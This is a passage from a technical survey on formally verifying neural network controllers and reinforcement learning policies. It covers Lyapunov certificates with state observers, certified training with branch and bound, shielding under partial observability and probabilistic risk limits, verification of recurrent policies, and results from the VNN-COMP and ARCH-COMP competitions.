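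Neither network comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, because training uses no reward and directly reduces violations of the conditions that the verifier later checks. As with ACAS Xu, the training method makes no difference to the verifier, so the case is still relevant to policies trained for reward. Marzari and colleagues list the method among those that apply directly to trained policies. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also note in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that earlier methods of this kind depend on a carefully tuned starting controller, which may come from reinforcement learning or classical control. Finding a certificate for a finished policy is difficult because the certificate must fit the policy as it is, whereas training here can adjust the controller to suit the certificate.

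### Why separate proofs are not enough

For a linear plant, engineers can design the controller and the observer separately because the action cancels out of f(x̂, u) − f(x, u), leaving a difference that depends only on the estimation error e = x̂ − x. In a nonlinear plant, this difference also depends on the state and the action, so the controller affects how quickly the error shrinks.

Even an observer whose error always shrinks can cause a failure. Take the plant

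next x = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1,

and a controller that chooses u = −2x̂, cut off at these limits. If the estimate is exact, the controller brings every starting value between −1 and 1 to 0. Suppose someone has also proved that the observer halves its error at every step. Now let x = 0.9 and x̂ = 0.1. The controller chooses −0.2, so the next x is 1.6. From there, even the strongest action gives 2.2, and x keeps growing. The estimate becomes accurate, but too late.

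A proof about x and e together can identify the safe starting states. Suppose |x| < 1 and |e| < 0.5. If the limits on u don't apply, the next x is −2e, which lies between −1 and 1. If x̂ is above 0.5, then u = −1 and x must be positive, so the next x is 2x − 1, which is also between −1 and 1. The case where x̂ is below −0.5 is symmetric. The error halves in every case, so x and e always stay within these bounds.

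### A Lyapunov function for the state and the error

Yang and colleagues therefore work with the joint state ξ = (x, e), which has twice as many variables as the plant. They train a function V that is 0 when the plant is at its goal and the state estimate is exact, and positive everywhere else. For both observer-based systems, V is a quadratic function whose form guarantees these two properties. The verifier has to check how V changes over time.

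It does so inside a box B around the goal. For a threshold ρ and a small constant κ > 0, every joint state ξ in B must satisfy at least one of two conditions:

1. V(next ξ) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(ξ), and the next ξ is in B.
2. V(ξ) ≥ ρ.

Let S be the part of B where V is below ρ. The second condition fails in S, so the first must hold. V therefore falls by at least a fraction κ at each step, and the loop stays in S. Both the distance from the goal and the estimation error go to zero. The argument for the docking certificates was similar, but it assumed an exactly known state.

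Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B, even at states from which the controller can't recover. They certified only the largest level set of V that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues give an example with two variables in which V is the squared distance from the goal and B is a square. Earlier methods certify the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of its area, while the new conditions certify the whole square. With eight variables, the corresponding ball would fill only 1.6% of the box.

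Yang and colleagues train the networks by following gradients to find violations, which takes much less computation than running a verifier. They add the violations to the training data and repeat. They also reward the observer for accurate predictions, because it can otherwise become unstable during training.

The verifier α,β-CROWN then receives a single computation that contains the plant, the sensors, both networks and V. It checks the two conditions by branch and bound, splitting B along its variables. The conditions are hardest to verify near the goal, where V and the required decrease both approach zero, so even a slightly loose bound makes the check fail. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the goal. They repeat the whole check for different values of ρ to find the largest valid one.

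The verifier treats e as a free variable, so the proof also covers estimates that no real sequence of readings would produce. This is sound but may make the condition stricter than necessary.

A coding mistake can make a proof miss part of the box, as happened with DITL, an earlier method for controllers that know the full state. DITL seemed to succeed on a six-variable model of an aircraft with vertical take-off. The check should have left out only a tiny region around the goal, where all six variables are within 0.1 of zero. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state in which *any* variable was within 0.1 of zero, which is about 47% of the volume of a box that extends from −1 to 1 on each axis. The DITL developers corrected the code, but training for this aircraft then failed.

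### Verification during training

The controllers of Yang and colleagues take a long time to verify because training removes individual violations without making the network easier to bound. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, address this with a method called CT-BaB:

1. Divide B into tens of thousands of smaller boxes.
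2. In each box, compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov conditions.
3. Train the controller, the observer and V to reduce these bounds.
4. Split every box that is still unproved in two, along the variable that gives the lowest training loss, and continue.
5. After training, pass the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the remaining unproved ones further.

Training could satisfy the conditions trivially by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave S nearly empty. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when too few random states lie in S.

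They tested the method on the systems of Yang and colleagues, among others. One is a pendulum that a motor must bring upright. The observer-based version measures only the angle. Another is a quadrotor drone simplified to move in a vertical plane. In the full-information version, the drone has six state variables and must hover at a fixed point. In the observer-based version, it only has to hold its height, using lidar measurements of its distance to the ground. This version has four state variables (height, tilt and their rates of change) and four estimation errors. The controllers and observers have only eight units per hidden layer.

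The table compares the two methods. "Share" is the volume of S divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues use for each system.

| System | Variables | Time, Yang | Share, Yang | Time, CT-BaB | Share, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 25 s | 32.5% | 2.2 s | 79.5% |
| Pendulum, observer | 4 | 94 s | 26.8% | 5.3 s | 52.3% |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
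| Quadrotor, observer | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.0007% | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

The observer-based systems took longer with both methods, but the extra time can't be attributed to the observer alone, because the two quadrotors have different tasks and the observer-based pendulum has a motor only a third as strong. The 94 seconds in the second row may also belong to a different version of the controller, since the region that Shi and colleagues attribute to the older method is larger than the whole box in the paper by Yang and colleagues.

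The shares for the last system are tiny partly because it has eight variables. A box with 0.0007% of the volume is still about 23% as long on each axis, and one with 0.1% is about 43% as long. CT-BaB's region is 164 times as large by volume, which is equivalent to less than doubling the length of each axis.

For the observer-based quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million during training, and 94% of them were proved by the end. The final verification started from these boxes and still needed 2.7 billion subproblems, compared with 154 million for the full-state quadrotor. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box instead, it didn't finish within 12 hours.

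CT-BaB takes longer to train, but its total time including training was 2.8 hours for the observer-based quadrotor, compared with 9 hours for the older method. For the full-state quadrotor, the total was 1.5 hours, compared with 1.2 for the older method. CT-BaB also produced a verified controller for the vertical take-off aircraft, on which the corrected DITL code had failed.

### Clipping away what is already proved

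Ordinary branch and bound keeps a whole box open even if the verifier has proved the property in most of it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) discards the proved part, using the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that an output is never negative. It computes that the output is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. This proves the property wherever x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, so only a triangle in one corner still has to be checked. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the original box to the smallest box that contains the triangle. Both variables then lie between 0 and 0.5, which reduces the area to search by three quarters.

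*Complete clipping* uses the triangle itself to improve the bounds inside the network. Suppose a ReLU receives z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. Over the original box, z ranges from −0.7 to 1.3, and over the smaller box from −0.7 to 0.3, so the ReLU could be active or inactive in either box. Over the triangle, z is at most −0.2, so the ReLU is always inactive and needs no further split. Computing each bound requires solving a small linear program. Zhou and colleagues solve these in large batches on a graphics processor, about 880 times as fast as Gurobi with a limit of ten iterations.

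They tested clipping on LSNC, a set of Lyapunov problems from the annual verification competition. All versions proved the same 40 properties:

| Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem takes longer to solve. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team reports a larger time saving for Lyapunov problems, with both problem size and running time reduced by more than 50%.

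The benefit is clearest on problems that could not be solved before. Zhou and colleagues took two full-state quadrotor tasks from Li and colleagues, whose training method gradually enlarges the box to include the system's paths to its goal. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN solved neither task within three days. Relaxed clipping solved the first in 58 hours, and complete clipping solved it in 22. Only complete clipping solved the second, in 29 hours.

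For the first task, Zhou and colleagues checked only the states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, so the drone can't jump over this thin shell, and if V decreases there, the drone stays in the region the shell encloses. But the check doesn't show that the drone reaches its goal.

### Noise, model errors and the starting estimate

Yang and colleagues consider uncertainty only in the initial conditions. They assume that the sensors are exact, that no wind acts on the drone, and that the observer predicts with the same equations that govern the plant. Shi and colleagues make the same assumptions about the plant and the sensors. Both studies model motion in discrete time steps (0.01 seconds for the quadrotors in CT-BaB), and the proofs don't cover the time between steps.

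A constant sensor error invalidates the conclusion. If the height sensor in the first example always reads 0.1 metres too high, the observer's estimate can settle 0.1 metres too high as well. Every reading then matches the observer's prediction, so the observer never corrects the error. The Lyapunov condition can't hold with such an error near the goal, where the required decrease is almost zero. With noise of a fixed size, a proof could at best show that the system gets close to its goal and stays close.

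The proof also applies only if the initial estimation error is small enough. For the quadrotor, B allows errors of at most 5 centimetres in height and 18 degrees in tilt, and S is much smaller than B. The drone can't check this condition because it doesn't know its true state, so someone has to guarantee it another way, for example by starting the drone from a known position.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, allow for disturbances by certifying the observer alone. They split the plant into a known linear part and an unknown part for everything else, including wind and nonlinear effects. The observer estimates both the state and the unknown part. The action directly affects only the linear part, so it cancels out of the equation for the estimation error, as in a fully linear plant. The certificate is a condition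 on a matrix built from the network's weights, and it can be checked without dividing the state space into boxes.

However, the method assumes a limit on how fast the unknown part changes. This part can depend on the plant's state, which the controller influences, so the limit is an assumption about the closed loop. The certificate also covers only the estimation error, and a shrinking error doesn't guarantee that the controller keeps the system stable, as the plant with the cut-off action showed.

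## Grid-world agents with a shield and incomplete observations

An observer keeps a single estimate of the state, so a proof has to bound its error. If the environment has finitely many states, an estimator can instead list all the states the agent might be in, and a shield can permit only the actions that are safe in every one of them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) trained agents with such a shield on small grid maps.

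Each task is modeled as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation.

### Acting safely in every possible state

Carr and colleagues call the set of possible states the *belief support*, B. At first it contains every possible starting state. After an action a and an observation z, the estimator replaces it with

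B′ = all states that a can lead to from some state in B and that can produce z.

Suppose a corridor has four cells. Cell 1 is the exit, cell 4 is a pit, and cells 2 and 3 look the same to the agent. The agent starts in cell 2 or 3 and can move left or right, but a move sometimes fails and leaves it where it is.

1. At the start, B = {2, 3}. Moving right could take the agent from cell 3 into the pit, so the shield blocks this move, even if the agent is actually in cell 2.
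2. Moving left can end only in cells 1, 2 or 3, so the shield permits it.
3. If the agent then sees the exit, B becomes {1}. Otherwise B is still {2, 3}, because the move may have failed.

If moves never failed, an agent that moved left and didn't see the exit would have to be in cell 2. B would shrink to {2}, and the shield would allow a move right.

The shield also has to look ahead. If cell 1 were a second pit, neither move would be safe for B = {2, 3}, so the shield would have to keep the agent from reaching B. Carr and colleagues call a belief support *winning* if some way of acting from it avoids all bad states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that can result from it is winning.

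An agent that obeys the shield never enters a bad state. It also eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long this takes. To compute the shield, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The model can include transitions that don't exist if the shield only has to avoid bad states, but it has to be exact to guarantee reaching the goal, because the only route to the goal in the model could depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

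### Training with the shield and removing it

The six tasks include Obstacle and Evade. In Obstacle, the agent moves through a maze and observes only whether its current cell is a trap or the exit. In Evade, the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and it can scan the whole map instead of moving. When the shield blocks the direct route, a scan can narrow down where the robot might be.

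Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested removing the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acts falls from 1 to 0, so the agent starts to receive penalties for unsafe choices while the shield still prevents most of them. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

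| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The shield also made learning faster. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps, while the same agent with a shield reaches the exit after about 47 and collects the reward. The benefit was small in Evade, where the shield mostly blocks moves that rarely lead to a collision. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield helped less and did not prevent violations.

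Carr and colleagues suggest that removing the shield after training could simplify formal verification, because a verifier would then have to analyse only the network. But some agents broke the requirement even after the shield was removed gradually, so no sound verifier could prove them safe.

### Policy, shield and environment as one Markov chain

An exact analysis of a small model can include the shield. The analysis tracks pairs (s, B), where s is the true state and B is a belief support. For each pair, the policy assigns a probability to each action, the shield removes the forbidden actions, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state and observation. The update rule then determines the next B. The pairs therefore form a *Markov chain*, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A probabilistic model checker can compute how likely the chain is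 to reach a bad state.

In the corridor, suppose a policy moves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Let p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of ending in the pit from cells 2 and 3. Failed moves only cause delay, so without a shield

p₂ = 0.2·p₃ and p₃ = 0.2 + 0.8·p₂.

The solution is p₂ ≈ 4.8% and p₃ ≈ 23.8%. If both starting cells are equally likely, the agent falls into the pit with probability 1/7, or about 14%. With the shield, B stays at {2, 3} until the agent sees the exit, so the agent always moves left and its probability of falling into the pit is 0. If 10% of moves fail, it reaches the exit after 1.67 moves on average. The same calculation therefore shows both that the shielded agent avoids the pit and that it reaches its goal, which remained an open question for the selective shield and the safety filters.

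*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects OpenAI Gym, a common training interface, to the model checker Storm. The tool runs the network on the model's states and builds the Markov chain from the network's choices. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses the tool to analyse policies for treating patients in intensive care. The tool can leave out the consequences of treatments the policy never chooses, which keeps the chain smaller than the full model.

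Much like Bak and Tran's method for ACAS Xu, this analysis does not use the network's internal structure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) therefore handles networks of any size, but it requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy. A policy that uses B depends on past observations, but it is memoryless once B is part of the state, as in the pairs above.

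### Where the computation becomes too large

With n states there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, which is 15 for the corridor but more than 10³⁰ for a map with 101 states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) measures how long it takes to compute a shield, and then divides the problem into parts. For example, it splits a map into quadrants, each including the cells just beyond its border. It computes a smaller shield for each part, and the agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it.

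| Task | States in the full model | Single shield | Several smaller shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The difficulty of computing a shield doesn't depend only on the number of states. A single shield for Obstacle, with 257 states, took more than three times as long to compute as one for Intercept, with 9,690. Nearly all cells in Obstacle look the same, so observations rule out few possibilities. In Intercept, the agent sees its surroundings and a central corridor.

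Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete tasks. The robot and vehicle experiments described earlier are exceptions, but their shields or filters received readings or state estimates directly and did not have to track a set of possible states.

### A risk limit for each action

A shield that tolerates no risk can block almost every action, so many shields permit an action if its risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines this risk as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The risks of permitted actions can add up to more than the threshold (see the introduction).

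*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shield lets an agent exceed its risk limit. The agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. In the third, a 10% chance of disaster is unavoidable. If the limit is 20%, the shield permits the risky action in the first state, because its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. It permits the risky action in the second state by the same calculation. But an agent that takes both risky actions has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of disaster.

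The excess grows with the length of the run. Suppose an agent repeatedly takes an action with a 1% risk of failure, although after each one it could have avoided all further risk. After 100 such actions, the probability of a failure is 63%. With a risk of 0.1% per action, it is almost 10%.

Pranger and Könighofer tested these two thresholds in MiniGridSafe, their extension of the MiniGrid library of grid tasks. The agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava. It slips with probability 0.1, north or south depending on the tile's tilt. This is ten times the probability the looser threshold allows, so the shield keeps the agent at a distance from the lava. On average over five training runs, the shielded agents fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

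In a second MiniGridSafe task, the agent must avoid a patrolling opponent. The tool computes risks as if the opponent always made the worst move for the agent. The threshold is 0, so no risk can accumulate, and the guarantee covers the whole run if the agent can play safely from the start. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught. The tool stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

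With a positive threshold, the agent can also enter a state in which every action is too risky. For example, an action with a risk of 1% might have a 10% chance of leading to a state where even the best action has a risk of 10%. In such a state, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky actions. The shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also permit actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest.

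### A risk limit for the whole run

A shield can limit the risk over a whole run, but only by blocking some policies that meet the limit. Heck and colleagues prove this with a model in which chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk of death must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets this limit, but if a policy takes it in both, the agent always dies. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. It must therefore either permit the fatal action in both rooms, which allows an unsafe policy, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

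Heck and colleagues therefore decide in advance which risks a shield will permit. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of choices the agent has made or tried to make. They permit another choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The decision can depend on everything that has happened in the run so far. An online version learns from the agent's runs, but it may change the shield only between runs, because changes during a run can break the guarantee.

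The table shows results for agents that maximise reward without regard to safety. "Risk" is the probability of reaching a bad state with the shield active, and "permitted" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through. The per-action shield limits how much each action may increase the risk.

| Task | Limit for the run | No-risk shield: permitted | Per-action shield: risk, permitted | Shield built from a log: risk, permitted |
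|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone, small map | 20% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20%, 66% |
| Drone, large map | 20% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20%, 74% |

In the power management task, the per-action shield blocked no actions, and the risk was almost ten times the limit. On the large drone map, the per-action shield led to less risk and blocked fewer actions than the new shield, but this was not guaranteed in advance. All of these shields need the true state and a complete probabilistic model.

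### Probabilities and incomplete observations together

A belief-support shield gives unlikely states the same weight as likely ones. In the corridor where 10% of moves fail, an agent that has moved left once without seeing the exit has only a 9% chance of being in cell 3, but the shield still blocks a move to the right. The problem is worse if a neural network interprets camera images, because the network may occasionally confuse almost any two states. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that the belief-support shield can be too cautious to use in such cases.

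Their own shield works with probabilities that it knows only approximately. From labelled test data, they compute an interval for the probability of each observation in each state. The estimator then keeps a range of possible probabilities for each state. In their example with two states, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The current observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

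0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it when the required probability is 0.5 and blocks it when it is 0.6.

The intervals describe each state separately, so unlike the conformal bounds in the taxiing section, they stay valid if a retrained policy visits some states more often. However, the guarantee covers only a limited number of steps and holds only with high probability over the test data. The estimator also has to solve a series of linear programs after every observation, which was too slow for the largest models in the tests. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models, but it lacks the proof.

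### Policies with their own memory

A *recurrent* policy has a built-in memory h, which it updates at every step:

(action, next h) = r(observation, h).

The memory can serve as a state estimator. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) trained policies with memory to balance a pole on a cart. The agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, so it has to infer the speeds from earlier observations.

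Verifying such a policy requires knowing which memory values can occur with which plant states. A memory value depends on the whole history of observations, which in turn depends on the policy's earlier actions. An exact description of these combinations therefore grows with every step, while simple bounds become too loose.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z, which starts at 0:

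next z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

The first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, so z always stays at 0. But interval bounds treat the two as independent, with the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. This bound is enough to prove z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three.

Their method first computes such bounds, uses them to determine whether as many ReLUs as possible are active or inactive, and passes the remaining problem to an exact mixed-integer solver. If the policy and the plant are piecewise linear, this can in principle decide every requirement over a fixed number of steps. For requirements without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case.

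Some cases are still solvable. To disprove that the agent eventually reaches a goal, the method searches for a cycle that avoids the goal, as whiRL does, but here the memory must also return to its earlier value. To prove that something always holds, the method looks for an invariant set. In the example, z = 0 is such a set because it always leads back to z = 0, so checking a single step proves z ≤ 2 for all time.

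Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a moon lander's tilt in wind is below 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The lander's policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table compares their method with two earlier ones.

| Steps | RNSVerify | Exact solver alone | Bounds and exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 s | 12.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 s | 396 s |

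The bounds alone settled the query for two steps. At ten steps, they still made the exact solver about 3.5 times as fast.

In the cart-pole task, the cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole within a given angle forever, starting with the cart at the centre and the pole upright. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, the method reported proofs for all four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a single layer of 16 units, it found violations in less than 3 seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, it had not answered two of the four queries after 10,000 seconds.

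Three of the four proofs are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. According to that description, they start from every possible state and show that the requirement holds one step later. But the stated range of cart positions extends to 4.8 units from the centre, and a cart can't move from there to within 1 unit of the centre in a single step. These proofs probably start from a smaller set of states, and they are valid for the whole run only if the system can't leave that set.

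Another approach is to replace the network's memory with a finite one. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a procedure that trains a recurrent policy, extracts a *finite-state controller* from it, checks this controller with a model checker and improves the policy if the check fails. The controller has a fixed number of memory states, so combined with a finite environment it forms a finite Markov chain. The extraction in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches the network's decisions as closely as possible on sampled runs. The controller and the network can still differ on other runs, so the proof applies to the deployed agent only if it runs the extracted controller.

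## What the annual tool competitions test

Most studies described so far tested a method on problems its developers had chosen, which makes the tools hard to compare. Two annual competitions run several tools on the same problems. VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, covers networks alone, and one category of ARCH-COMP covers closed loops.

### VNN-COMP: one network, one query

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network is a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. The property is a text file in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. As in the introduction, these constraints describe the unwanted behaviour. Each team chooses among cloud machines of equal cost.

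A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it gives up or runs out of time. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a group of related problems) gets 100 and no tool gets less than 0. Because one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, a single mistake on a benchmark with 12 problems reduces the score to 0.

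For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If the tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that reported a proof loses points. Otherwise the proof counts as correct.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The July 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track, divided into 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top six:

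| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score (of 2,400) | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2 | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1 |

NeuralSAT's wrong answers all came from two benchmarks, on which it scored 0. Without the penalties, it would have finished third. The count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples.

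Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck combines most of the established techniques, including adjustable linear bounds, a mixed-integer solver, and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

Much of the competition is easy enough for a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which answered 1,551 problems correctly, or 46% of the total. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients and then tries the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting.

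### Larger systems merged into one network

The first version of VNN-LIB could describe only a single network with simple constraints. Anyone who wanted to submit a larger system had to build the rest of it into the network.

LinearizeNN does this with the taxiing aircraft. It joins the image generator and the controller, so the combined network has four inputs, the position, the heading and two latent variables. The property concerns a simpler replacement for this network. In each small region of inputs, a linear formula Ax + b approximates the steering output y, and the verifier has to prove that

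Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u,

where l and u are the lowest and highest permitted errors. A closed-loop analysis could then use the formula and its error bounds instead of the network. But VNN-LIB could not compare an output with an input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side and a layer that evaluates the formula.

The ml4acopf benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run a power grid. A second part of the network calculates how far each prediction violates the grid's physical and technical limits. This calculation had to be part of the network because its formulas contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support.

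One application in the NN4Sys benchmark is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original design is a cascade, in which the first network's prediction determines which second network runs. Verification tools did not support this switch, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to do the whole job. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the cascade. A shield that switches to a backup controller poses the same difficulty for verification tools.

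The table shows how many problems the top four tools solved. Its problem sets include cersyve, which is based on Yang's control tasks, and LSNC, the Lyapunov problems on which Zhou and colleagues tested clipping.

| Benchmark | Contents of the network | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | policy alone | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| LinearizeNN | image generator, controller, linear formula | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
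| cersyve | safety certificate, policy, plant | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| LSNC | Lyapunov function, controller, plant | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | predictor, grid formulas | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| NN4Sys | database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |

Adding parts to a verification problem doesn't always make it harder. Nine of the 13 tools solved all of LinearizeNN, but only two proved any LSNC property, although the LSNC network has just 275 parameters. LSNC even replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network to avoid sines and cosines, so the proofs apply only to this approximate model of the drone.

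None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe attaches a shield or safety filter to a policy.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. The old version had no precise grammar, so each tool had its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. A property can now contain nonlinear formulas and refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. A user could declare an estimator and a policy separately and require that the estimator's output be the policy's input. Two copies of a policy could represent two successive decisions, as in whiRL, or two similar situations, as in diffRL.

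Every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in the new format, but tools used the old version for constructs they didn't support. Four benchmarks in a secondary track used only the new format, and two of them were based on ACAS Xu. One tests monotonicity, and all 50 of its properties were false. In the other, which apparently compares pairs of networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

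### ARCH-COMP: the controller and its plant

The ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers doesn't rank its participants. In 2026, four tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found the verdicts essentially unchanged. The main difference was speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote some of its libraries, which cut its time on one double-pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

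The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Each one receives the exact state of the plant at fixed intervals, and its output stays constant until the next reading. The format therefore doesn't allow for a state estimator, a policy with memory, or a shield. Even switching between networks is a problem, and the CORA and JuliaReach teams had to write separate programs for VerticalCAS, which selects one of nine networks at each step.

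Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the source of the controllers in only two benchmarks: docking, which no tool has settled, and a navigation task. Most of the other networks learned from an existing controller. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a network to copy another controller's actions. *Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead at every decision, which takes a lot of computation, so a network that imitates it can save time. Sasaki and colleagues do not state how the quadrotor, cart-pole and VerticalCAS networks were trained.

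The table shows the results where the controller's origin is known, except for docking. In TORA, a rotating arm has to steady a cart attached to a spring.

| Benchmark | Origin of the controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard | reinforcement learning | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust | reinforcement learning on sets | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
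| Unicycle | model predictive control | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7.1 s |
| Cruise control | model predictive control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU network | model predictive control | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s |
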